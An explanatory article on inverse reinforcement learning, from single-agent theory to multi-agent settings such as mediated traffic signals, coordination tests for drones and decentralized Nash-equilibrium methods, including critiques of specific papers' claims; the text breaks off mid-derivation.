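# Learning a shared reward from demonstrations of multi-agent systems

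## Inverse reinforcement learning, and what changes when there are many agents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour and a description of the environment. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it the mathematical form that most later work starts from. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system optimises.

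IRL is useful in practice because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver weighs speed, the distance to the car ahead, the position of the kerb, the nuisance of changing lanes and much else. Even people who drive well cannot state the weights, but someone can record them driving. The recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions taken, is called a demonstration. The agent who produced it is the expert, and whoever runs the learning method on it is the analyst.

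Nearly all of the basic theory concerns a single expert. It does not apply unchanged to systems with many experts, such as traffic junctions, teams of robots and flocks of birds.

### The problem for one agent

The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of $n$ states and a set of $k$ actions. Each action $a$ has a transition matrix $P_a$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$, so every row sums to 1. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state, and one can write it as a vector of length $n$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in every state, and its value in state $s$ is the expected discounted total of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows it:

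$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right].$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The forward problem is to find such a policy for a given $R$. In the inverse problem, the analyst looks for an $R$ under which the expert's policy is optimal, given the states, actions, transition matrices, discount factor and either that policy or a sample of its trajectories.

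Ng and Russell found an exact test for such rewards. Number the actions afresh in each state so that the expert's choice is always $a_1$. The value vector then satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$: the reward now, plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. By Bellman's optimality principle, a policy is optimal exactly when no state offers a better action, judged by the values of the policy itself. Taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards is worth $R(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The term $R(s)$ is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. What remains, in the proof that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students, is $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ for every other action $a$, state by state. Substituting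 the expression for $V$ gives the Ng and Russell condition:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \ne a_1.$$

This is a list of $n(k-1)$ linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and each action the expert passed over.

A world with two states, 0 and 1, is small enough to work through by hand. The action "go to 1" leads to state 1 from anywhere, "go to 0" leads to state 0 from anywhere, and the expert always goes to 1. Then

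$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \\ 0 & \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows of the difference between the two transition matrices are $(-1, 1)$. Multiplying by the inverse leaves each row unchanged, because $\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$. Both inequalities are therefore $-R(0) + R(1) \ge 0$, or $R(1) \ge R(0)$.

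The behaviour reveals nothing more than this, so many different rewards are consistent with it. A reward of 5 in state 1 and 0 in state 0 satisfies the inequalities, as does 5 in state 1 and 4.99 in state 0, or 5 in both. A constant reward satisfies them in every Markov decision process, because every policy then earns the same and the inequalities hold as equalities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero reward degenerate for this reason, since it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The problem is ill-posed, and more data will not fix that. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the reward stays unidentified even when the analyst has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

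Ng and Russell added a preference among the rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. Their linear programme maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best action, summed over states, minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. It also caps the absolute value of each reward at $R_{\max}$. In the two-state world, the solution depends more on the analyst's choice of $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ than on the expert's behaviour. The programme maximises $2(R(1) - R(0)) - \lambda(|R(0)| + |R(1)|)$, which gives $R_{\max}$ in state 1 and $-R_{\max}$ in state 0 when $\lambda$ is below 2, and zero in both states when $\lambda$ is above 2.

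The problem is a little harder when the analyst must estimate the transition matrices from data. Komanduru and Honorio define an environment as supporting the expert's policy with margin $\beta$ if some reward vector whose absolute entries sum to 1 satisfies every inequality by at least $\beta$. In the two-state world, $\beta$ can be as large as 1. They prove that on the order of $(n^2/\beta^2)\log(nk)$ samples are enough for their method to return, with high probability, a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal in the true environment. They also show that no finite number of samples is enough when no reward gives a positive margin.

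### Two standard remedies

Abbeel and Ng aim to match the expert's performance rather than recover its reward. They describe each state by a few measurable features $\phi(s)$ and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where the vector $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \mid \pi]$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. If the features mark the two states of the small world, "always go to 1" from state 0 with $\gamma = 0.9$ has feature expectations $(1, 9)$. Two policies with nearly equal feature expectations earn nearly equal reward whatever the weights are, so it is enough to match the expert's feature expectations. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats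 every policy found so far by the largest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Some policy in the collection, or a random mixture of several, then performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert on the true reward. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights the algorithm finds need not be the expert's. This hardly matters for imitation, but it makes the guarantee less useful to an analyst who wants to know what reward a shoal of fish is pursuing.

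Maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues brought into IRL in 2008, treats the expert as someone who usually but not always acts optimally. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the observed feature expectations. Suresh's *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, since it assumes the least beyond the data. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a trajectory under this distribution is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the two-state world, each step then leads to state 1 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(R(1)-R(0))})$. A constant reward would make both states equally likely, so if the agent goes to state 1 nine times in ten, that is evidence against a constant reward and for a difference of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. According to *Reward Identification in Inverse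 Reinforcement Learning*, the familiar example of the constant reward has therefore misled people into thinking that no model of behaviour lets an analyst identify rewards. However, adding 100 to the reward of both states still changes no prediction, and if the expert never goes to state 0, the estimated difference grows without bound. The analyst can also learn from the expert's mistakes only by assuming that they follow this exponential pattern.

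### What several agents change

With one agent, "optimal" has a fixed meaning once the reward is given. With two, the best action for one depends on what the other does. The usual model is the Markov game, which Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as follows. There are $N$ agents and a set of global states, each a full description of the environment and everyone in it. All agents act at once, and their joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$ determines the probabilities of the next state. Agent $i$ has its own reward $R^i(s, \mathbf{a})$, which may depend on everyone's actions, and its own policy $\pi^i$. Write $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of all the others. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone:

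$$V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \ge V^i(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i, \text{ every alternative } \tilde\pi^i \text{ and every state.}$$

An analyst who watches several agents has to decide in what sense to treat their behaviour as optimal. One option is to assume a joint optimum, in which the agents take the joint action that is best for the group, either because a controller picks it or because they agree perfectly. The group then acts as a single agent with a very large set of actions, and the Ng and Russell condition applies unchanged. The other option is to assume an equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given what the others do.

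The choice changes what the analyst can infer. Suppose there are two copies of the two-state agent, giving the global states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and both always go to 1. If a controller moves them to maximise a team reward $R$, it could have sent them to any of the four states, so $R(1,1)$ must be at least as large as the other three values. If the agents act independently, the analyst can infer only that agent 1 does not prefer (0,1) to (1,1) and that agent 2 does not prefer (1,0) to (1,1). Neither inequality involves (0,0), because neither agent can reach it by changing its own policy while the other keeps going to 1. A team reward of 10 in (0,0), 1 in (1,1) and 0 elsewhere therefore fits the equilibrium reading, since an agent that switched to 0 alone would reduce the reward from 1 to 0. It contradicts the controller reading, since a controller would have sent both agents to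 (0,0).

Observing an equilibrium therefore rules out fewer rewards than observing an optimum does. Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour an equilibrium, and use a one-shot hunting game to show how large it is. Two hunters each choose stag or hare, and the analyst sees both choose stag. This implies that neither hunter would get a higher reward by switching to hare while the other stays with stag. It doesn't constrain any other rewards. In the usual version of the game, both choosing hare is also an equilibrium. One feasible reward gives each hunter 2 if both choose stag, 0 if they split and −1 if both choose hare, so both choosing hare is no longer an equilibrium. Another gives each hunter 2 if both choose stag and −10 if both choose hare, and if they split it gives 2 to the one who chose hare and −1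 to the one who chose stag. This makes the two split outcomes equilibria as well, though they aren't in the usual game. An analyst who used either learned reward to predict the hunters' behaviour in new circumstances could be badly wrong.

Different equilibria of one game can have different values, and the demonstration does not show why the agents settled on the one they did. This problem does not arise with a single agent, because all its optimal policies have the same value. Freihaut and Ramponi extend the entropy idea to games by giving each agent a bonus for randomness in its policy. They argue that this makes the equilibrium unique, but that is true only when the bonus is large enough. For example, if two agents earn 1 for matching each other's choice and 0 otherwise, a small bonus still leaves three equilibria.

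Nash equilibrium is only one of the solution concepts that could describe the agents' behaviour, and the data do not directly show which one applies. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) distinguishes five inverse problems for two agents, one for each solution concept. In one, the agents cooperate to maximise their total reward. Another assumes a correlated equilibrium, in which they follow a common signal that neither gains by ignoring.

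The next difficulty is size. If each of $N$ agents has two local states and two actions, there are $2^N$ global states and $2^N$ joint actions. For ten agents that is 1,024 of each, and the Ng and Russell condition, applied to a controller, becomes more than a million inequalities. Komanduru and Honorio's sufficient number of samples, with the margin held fixed, is about 2.6 million times as large here as in the two-state world. This is an upper bound, and far fewer samples may be enough, but Freihaut and Ramponi's bound for games also contains the number of states times the product of all the agents' action counts. A modest flock of a hundred agents has about $10^{30}$ global states, too many for any method that lists them.

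The last change is in what each agent can observe. In a basic Markov game, every agent can base its action on the global state. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), each agent receives only a local observation, which is part of the global state, and must choose its action from its own observations. A Dec-POMDP still has global states, joint actions and transition probabilities, and all its agents share one reward. Suresh's primer distinguishes two further models that lie between the Markov game and the Dec-POMDP.

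| Model | Reward | What each agent perceives | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov game | One for each agent | Global state | Each agent maps the global state to its own action |
| Multi-agent Markov decision process | Common to all | Global state | One joint policy maps the global state to a joint action |
| Decentralised Markov decision process | Common to all | Its own local state; all local states together make up the global state | Each agent maps its local state to its own action |
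| Dec-POMDP | Common to all | A local observation, possibly incomplete even when pooled with the others | Each agent maps its own observations to its own action |

When agents observe only part of the state, IRL can infer the wrong reward if it assumes they saw all of it. Suppose a robot with a low battery drives past a charging station that is outside its sensor range. If IRL uses the global state, it will infer that the robot places little value on charging, because the robot appears to have passed up a chance to charge. But the robot couldn't detect the station, so driving past it is not evidence of how much the robot values charging.

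### What "shared reward" can mean, and who knows what

Work on multi-agent IRL often uses "shared reward" in one of three senses. The first is a common team reward, a single function of the global state and the joint action whose value every agent receives. In a team of delivery robots with this reward, each robot earns 1 whenever any of them brings in a box. The second is a weighted sum of individual rewards, $\sum_i w_i R^i(s, \mathbf{a})$. Each robot's own reward might be its deliveries minus its power use, and a controller called a central mediator chooses the joint action that maximizes the sum. The analyst cannot separate the weights from the rewards using the mediator's behaviour alone, because doubling one robot's weight and halving its reward leaves the sum unchanged.

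The shared reward may instead be one function that every agent applies to its own local observation. For example, every robot might follow the rule "1 if another robot is within two metres, 0 otherwise". Robots in a cluster then earn 1 while an isolated robot earns 0. Agents that share a reward in this way need not have the same interests. If the rule is "1 if I am on the charger" and there is only one charger, the robots compete for it.

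*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a framework in which two agents, a human and a robot, also share one reward. Both are rewarded by the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start, so the learner is one of the agents. In multi-agent IRL as the term is used here, the learner is an analyst outside the group.

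Assumptions about what the analyst knows are separate from assumptions about what the agents know, and one can know much more than the other. A camera above a tank records the position of every fish, so the analyst has the global state, while each fish senses only its neighbours. The analyst's information can also be incomplete. The camera records where the fish went but not what they were trying to do, so the analyst must reconstruct their actions from their positions. Suresh notes that the analyst typically has the expert's states, actions and transition probabilities, and that model-free methods don't need the transition probabilities. Knowing what the analyst has doesn't determine what the agents know about the global state or about one another's rewards and policies. The most common mistake is to assume that the agents know what the analyst knows, as in the case of the robot and the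 charging station.

### Self-organising systems and the first multi-agent methods

A self-organising system is a group whose order arises from local interactions, with no controller and no agent that knows the global state. Flocks and shoals are the standard natural examples. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, point out that such groups withstand the failure of individual members and adapt quickly, and that in large groups, interactions between neighbours often shape the collective motion more than the complexity of any single agent does. How a goal for the group translates into rules for its members is poorly understood. IRL might help explain this if it could infer from the group's motion the reward that each member follows.

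Šošić and colleagues found few methods that could do so for more than one agent, and sorted them into three groups. Natarajan and colleagues (2010), whose work Freihaut and Ramponi count as the first extension of IRL to several agents, assume a central mediator, which Šošić and colleagues reject as clearly inappropriate for a self-organising system. Reddy and colleagues (2012) do not use a mediator, but they assume that every agent knows the global state. Dufton and Larson (2009) work from mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets rules and payments so that self-interested agents behave as the designer wishes. Their framework can adjust a known reward but cannot learn one entirely from demonstrations. Šošić and colleagues' own model, the swarMDP, requires neither a mediator nor a global view, but it assumes that all agents are interchangeable.

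## Traffic lights under a central controller

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues pose the IRL problem for several agents in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), using traffic signals as their example. Their road map has four intersections, with one agent controlling the signals at each. Two of the intersections are next to a highway and have different needs from the other two. A setting that suits one intersection can be bad for its neighbour, so they assume a central mediator that sets all the signals to maximise a weighted sum of the four agents' rewards. The analyst sees only what each signal does, not the mediator itself, and must infer the agents' rewards and, from them, the mediator's.

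### Average reward

Traffic signals run indefinitely, and discounting can favour policies that do well for a few minutes and badly afterwards. Natarajan and colleagues therefore use the average reward per time step, $\rho$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state satisfies

$$V^\pi(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P^{\pi(s)}_{ss'}\, V^\pi(s') - \rho,$$

where $r(s)$ is the immediate reward and $P^{\pi(s)}_{ss'}$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. They call $r(s) - \rho$ the average-adjusted reward. The value of a state is the expected total of these adjusted rewards from that state onwards.

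Suppose the agent in the two-state world always goes to 1, and earns 5 in state 1 and 2 in state 0. Its average reward is 5 wherever it starts, because one step in state 0 doesn't change the long-run average. It earns 3 less on its first step if it starts in state 0, so $V(0) = V(1) - 3$. The equation for state 1 becomes $V(1) = 5 + V(1) - 5$, which is true for any $V(1)$. The equations therefore determine only the difference between the two values.

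This is a problem because the Ng and Russell condition comes from solving for the values by inverting a matrix. Without a discount factor, that matrix is $I - P_{a_1}$, which has no inverse because its rows all sum to zero. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with $I - (1-\epsilon)P_{a_1}$ for some small $\epsilon$. They warn against treating $1-\epsilon$ as a discount factor, because $\epsilon$ is not used to choose actions once the rewards are learned. However, the condition they solve to infer the rewards is exactly the Ng and Russell condition with $\gamma = 1-\epsilon$. This does little harm because, for any given reward, a policy that is optimal with discounting also has the highest average reward once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

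Later work developed the average-reward approach for single agents. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, point out that earlier methods assume the analyst knows the expert's discount factor. An analyst usually cannot measure this factor, and their method does not need it.

### The weighted sum of rewards

With $M$ agents, each state has $M$ values, one per agent, and the Bellman equation holds separately for each. The action in the equation is now the joint action, which in the traffic example is the setting of all four signals. The mediator gives agent $i$ a weight $w_i$ and picks the joint action with the highest weighted total value.

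Let $\theta_i$ be the list of agent $i$'s average-adjusted rewards, one for each global state, and let $\Theta$ be the matrix with these lists as its columns. The mediator's own reward is then $\Theta w$. If $a_1$ is the joint action that the group took, the condition for it to be optimal is

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - P_{a_1})^{-1}\,\Theta w \ge 0 \quad \text{for every joint action } a \ne a_1.$$

The derivation uses the same immediate reward for every action in a state, so it covers only rewards that depend on the state alone.

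Setting every reward to zero satisfies the condition, as it does with one agent. Natarajan and colleagues deal with this much as Ng and Russell did. Writing $\theta = \Theta w$, they maximise

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - P_{a_1})^{-1}\theta \;-\; \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert,$$

subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of each reward. Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$, and $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the penalty on large rewards.

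If the weights are unknown, the programme contains products of two unknowns, $w_i$ and $\theta_i$, and is no longer convex. In a convex problem, any point halfway between two solutions of the constraints also satisfies them, but that fails here. A weight of 1 and a reward of 1 contribute 1 to the sum, as do a weight of 0.25 and a reward of 4, but the point halfway between them, a weight of 0.625 and a reward of 2.5, contributes about 1.56. A solver can then get stuck at a poor solution with no sign that a better one exists. Natarajan and colleagues leave this problem for later work and give every agent the weight $1/M$, though any other known weights would also have made the problem tractable. Equal weights are an odd choice for their example, since they introduced weights so that the signals near the highway could count for more.

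Knowing the weights is not enough to determine the individual agents' rewards, because the objective and the optimality condition depend only on the sum $\theta$. With equal weights, for example, subtracting 10 from one signal's reward in some global state and adding 10 to another's in the same state leaves the sum unchanged. The full programme can therefore recover at best the mediator's reward.

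The joint problem for all four signals in the experiment is far too large to solve. Each signal has 81 local states and 4 settings, so the four together have $81^4$, or about 43 million, global states and 256 joint settings. This gives about 11 billion inequalities, compared with 243 for a single signal.

### Splitting the problem by agent

Natarajan and colleagues make the problem manageable by splitting the state space by agent and slightly changing the objective. The joint programme then becomes $M$ separate ones, each an ordinary single-agent IRL problem. They say they assume only that the controller's joint action divides into individual agents' actions, but an exact split also requires each agent's next state to depend only on its own state and action, and its reward only on its own state. Under these conditions, the joint value is a weighted sum of the agents' separate values, and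 the controller maximises it by maximising each one separately.

Under these conditions, the mediator picks the same setting for each signal that the signal would have picked alone, and the weights make no difference as long as they are positive. The mediator and its weights matter only when the agents affect one another, and in that case the split is no longer exact. In their introduction, Natarajan and colleagues reject learning each agent's reward separately, because what is best for one agent may be bad for another. But in the traffic experiment they learn the rewards separately and combine them afterwards.

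Real intersections do affect one another, since cars that leave one arrive at the next. A transition matrix estimated for one intersection therefore reflects how the neighbouring signals behaved during the recording. If a controller later changes all four policies, the matrix may no longer describe the traffic correctly.

### The traffic experiment

In the simulator, cars appear at random places with random destinations and drive at constant speed along the shortest route. Each signal has one setting for north–south traffic, one for east–west traffic, and two for different pairs of left turns. For each setting, the signal's state records whether the density of cars waiting for it is low, medium or high, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states.

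The expert was a handwritten decision list for each signal. One list began roughly like this: if traffic for setting 1 is high, choose setting 1; otherwise, if traffic for setting 4 is high, choose setting 4; otherwise, if traffic for setting 1 is medium, choose setting 1. The lists for the two signals near the highway gave the north–south direction top priority. Natarajan and colleagues used these rules to generate about 15,000 state-action pairs for each agent.

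They then solved the programme with three different penalties. The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute rewards, gave non-zero rewards in only a few states. The L-infinity penalty, based on the largest absolute reward, produced sharp contrasts between states, with high rewards in those the expert visited often. The L2 penalty, based on squared rewards, spread smaller differences over most states. The same demonstrations gave three different reward functions, and the data do not show which of them, if any, the expert had.

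After learning the rewards, Natarajan and colleagues used them to train a new controller, the learner, with an average-reward reinforcement learning algorithm. The learner chooses settings at random, with higher probability for those of higher value. Its agreement with the expert rose with the number of training examples up to about 8,000 and then fell. They attribute the fall to the learner beginning to improve on the expert.

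The congestion test compared the expert with a learner trained on 16,000 examples with the L1 penalty, counting the vehicles waiting at the intersections, averaged over 20 time steps. The number of waiting vehicles rose sharply during the simulation under the expert but stayed almost constant under the learner. The expert's decision lists kept serving the busiest priority direction while queues built up elsewhere, whereas the learner rotated between settings.

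### Did the method recover the expert's reward?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their experiments "conclusively prove that the learner learns the correct reward function". The traffic experiment cannot show this. Its expert followed hand-written rules that were not derived from a reward, so there was no correct reward to compare with the learned one.

The lower congestion does not support the claim either. The programme allows only rewards that make the expert's action optimal in every state, so in the model estimated from the data, no policy can earn more of the recovered reward than the expert. If the learner reduces congestion, either the recovered reward measures something other than congestion or the estimated model describes the traffic inaccurately. The expert's rules also put the highway direction ahead of other queues. A learner that shares green time more evenly may be a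 better controller, but it does not follow the expert's priorities.

The falling agreement is also hard to explain as an improvement. With a reward that satisfies the constraints, an optimal learner should agree with the expert wherever the best action is unique, and more data should increase agreement by making the estimated model more accurate. Random action selection could account for part of the disagreement. In a two-page workshop version with the same title, Natarajan and colleagues compare the two policies in five selected states. The expert always takes the same action in each, while the learner takes that action only 30 to 43 per cent of the time. Random selection also makes a signal rotate between settings, so a signal that ignored the demonstrations and switched at random might have prevented some of the queues too. The congestion test compares the learner only with the decision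 lists, not with a random signal.

The workshop version also describes a simpler experiment that does include a central controller. A hand-coded controller directs agents trying to reach the centre of a 5×5 grid. The learned value function is highest at the centre and falls off steadily towards the edges. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a proof of concept that the method can retrieve the true reward and values. The shape is as hoped, but it is weak evidence about the reward, because either a single large reward at the centre or smaller rewards that increase towards the centre would produce it.

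Later, *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020) reports that learned rewards can lead agents to behave like the experts without being highly correlated with the experts' true rewards. Cao, Li and Wang (2026) give a clearer example in *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*, which studies cooperative populations whose agents minimise the sum of everyone's costs. In one simulation, the expert responds to the two components of an agent's state with strengths of 8.467 and −4.923, and the learner responds with strengths of 8.454 and −4.927. The true cost puts weights of 3 and 2 on the squares of the two components and none on their product, while the recovered cost puts weights of about 56 and 19 on the squares and a large negative weight on the product. The paper proves that several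 sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, so the difference in weights is not a failure of the algorithm.

### Where the mediator comes in

The mediator exists only in the model that the analyst fits to the traffic data. Each decision list uses only the traffic at its own intersection, and no one chose the four settings together.

Natarajan and colleagues describe the demonstrations inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that they learn rewards from the agents' "uncoordinated behavior" and that a controller then learns to coordinate the agents. In the introduction, they assume that a mediator already controls the agents during the demonstration. The difference matters because the condition assumes a joint optimum, which independent agents need not reach. With an exact split by agent, both descriptions imply the same behaviour, so an experiment that relies on the split cannot distinguish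 between them.

The method needs several other assumptions, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge two of them as limits: the state is fully observed, and the weights are known. In a self-organising system, the analyst may still know the global state, but no agent can use it to choose an action. There may be no weights to know, because nobody adds up the agents' rewards. The method also assumes that the joint action divides into individual actions, which still holds because each agent chooses its own. A central controller could use the joint reward to direct the whole group, but a self-organising system has no such controller, and a starling that sees only a few neighbours cannot evaluate the reward.

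The case for a mediator is much stronger in traffic control. A city can connect its signals to one computer, and it wants a good result for the whole network, so it does not need to infer a separate reward for each signal. If human operators already run the network well but cannot write down their priorities, a joint reward inferred from their decisions is a reasonable starting point for automating the work. The city can test directly whether the resulting controller performs well, which matters more than whether the operators really maximised that reward.

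This defence requires a good connection between the controller and the agents. *Task-Oriented Data Compression for Multi-Agent Communications Over Bit-Budgeted Channels* (2020) shows that a controller with instant access to every agent's observations turns the team's task into a single-agent problem. Such a controller sets an upper bound on the team's performance, but it needs a permanent link of unlimited capacity to every agent, which many remote applications lack.

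The agents must also have no choice about taking part. A traffic signal has no interests of its own, but a driver or a company does. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies mediators that agents may join or leave. A mediator that only maximises total welfare ignores the agents' incentives, so an agent may do better by staying outside. The paper proposes constraining the mediator so that each agent that joins does at least as well as it would outside, and agents that stay outside cannot exploit those that joined.

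### Testing whether a group is coordinated

An analyst can try to test for coordination instead of assuming it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents this as the main difference between its approach and earlier multi-agent IRL. The method comes from economics. If a shopper could have afforded a second basket but bought the first, the shopper must like the first at least as much. Afriat's theorem (1967) gives the exact conditions under which a list of prices and purchases is consistent with a shopper who maximises some fixed utility.

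Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, apply the idea to a group of drones that a radar is tracking. At time $t$ the radar sends a signal described by a list of positive numbers $\alpha_t$, and drone $i$ responds with a manoeuvre $\beta_t^i$. The numbers in $\alpha_t$ act as prices. The drones have a common allowance, which limits how precisely the radar can track them on average. They count as coordinated if their manoeuvres maximise

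$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mu^i f^i(\beta^i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_t^\top \sum_{i=1}^{M} \beta^i \le 1,$$

where $f^i$ is drone $i$'s utility and $\mu^i$ is its weight. This is the mediator's weighted sum again, though each radar signal poses a separate problem and there is no Markov decision process. It needs no actual controller. Krishnamurthy interprets the weights as bargaining power, so the drones could have reached the outcome by agreement. Such an outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no drone could do better without another doing worse.

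The utilities are unknown, but the analyst does not have to search through them. Snow and Krishnamurthy's theorem says that the data are consistent with coordination exactly when there are positive numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i$ such that

$$\lambda_t^i\,\big(\alpha_t^\top\beta_s^i - \alpha_t^\top\beta_t^i\big) \ge u_s^i - u_t^i \quad \text{for all times } s, t \text{ and every drone } i.$$

A linear programme can check this quickly. If the numbers exist, they also give a possible utility for each drone, which the analyst can use to predict the drone's response to a new signal.

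Suppose the prices are 1 and 0.5 at time 1, and a drone responds with $(0.8, 0.4)$. At time 2 the prices are 0.5 and 1, and it responds with $(0.4, 0.8)$. Each response uses the full allowance of 1, but the other response would have used only 0.8 at the same prices. The drone therefore preferred the first response at time 1 and the second at time 2. No utility that increases with both components is consistent with both choices, so the drone fails the test.

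Measurements are noisy, so even a perfectly coordinated group may fail the exact test. Snow and Krishnamurthy calculate how far they would have to relax the inequalities for the data to pass, and compare this with the relaxation that noise alone could require. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can then keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a coordinated group below any chosen level.

They tested the detector on three simulated drones in 300 runs of ten random radar signals each. For the coordinated group, they computed responses that maximise the equally weighted sum of three utilities: the product of a manoeuvre's two components, their sum, and the second multiplied by the square root of the first. Their definition requires concave utilities, but the first and third are not concave. With these utilities, the exact optimum gives the whole allowance to a single drone at each signal,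 which makes this an unusual test of coordination. For the uncoordinated group, they drew every response at random. The detector's score for the coordinated group stayed at its maximum of 1 at every noise level tested. The score for the random group rose with the noise, so the detector became more likely to mistake random responses for coordination.

Snow and Krishnamurthy also tested a way of estimating the utilities that guards against the worst plausible errors in the data. With five radar signals per run, it reduced the worst-case prediction error from about 6.5 to 5.7 and the average error from about 6.0 to 5.1.

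The detector's main weakness is that it examines each drone separately, since no inequality contains the manoeuvres of two different drones. Three selfish drones, each maximising its own utility within a fixed third of the allowance, would therefore pass the test without communicating. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that the test can show whether drones are coordinating or following independent policies, but their experiment compares coordinated drones only with random ones. This comparison shows that the detector can distinguish purposeful behaviour from random behaviour, but selfish drones also behave purposefully.

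A mediator with fixed weights would act like a single agent with one utility for the group's total manoeuvre, so the totals would also have to pass the test. Suppose two drones split the responses from the earlier example, with one using only the first component, 0.8 and then 0.4, and the other only the second, 0.4 and then 0.8. Each drone passes on its own, because its share of the allowance may have changed between the two signals. Their totals, $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$, fail, so no mediator with fixed weights could have produced these data. Snow and Krishnamurthy state their theorem for fixed weights, but their inequalities fit Krishnamurthy's more general definition, in which the weights can change with every signal. An analyst who suspects a controller with fixed weights should therefore check the totals as well.

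It can be hard to tell whether a group is coordinating, even when all its members have the same objective. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) treats coordinated behaviour as a joint optimum and uncoordinated behaviour as a Nash equilibrium. When actions are continuous, the two differ in the curvature of the objective. For example, suppose one agent chooses $x$, the other chooses $y$, and both want to minimise $x^2 + y^2 - 3xy$. At $(0,0)$ neither agent can lower the cost alone, but moving together to $(1,1)$ lowers it from 0 to −1. The slopes are zero at $(0,0)$, as they would be at a joint optimum, so an analyst who knows only the slopes cannot tell whether the agents have reached a joint optimum or only a Nash equilibrium.

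## Independent agents at an equilibrium who all know the global state

Without a mediator, each agent pursues its own reward and must account for what the others do. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012) assume that such agents are rational players at a Nash equilibrium and that the analyst knows every agent's policy. Under these assumptions, the group's problem splits into one problem per agent, each with almost the same form as Ng and Russell's. Cooperation is a special case in which all agents maximise one common reward.

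Natarajan and colleagues also split their traffic problem by agent, but the split is exact only if the intersections do not affect one another. Reddy and colleagues allow agents to affect one another in any way, because their method treats the other agents' policies as fixed while solving for one agent's reward.

### One problem for each agent

The inequality for each agent follows from these assumptions in a few steps. If only agent $i$ considers changing its policy, the others behave like part of its environment, since they respond to each state with fixed probabilities. When agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is an average over what the others might do:

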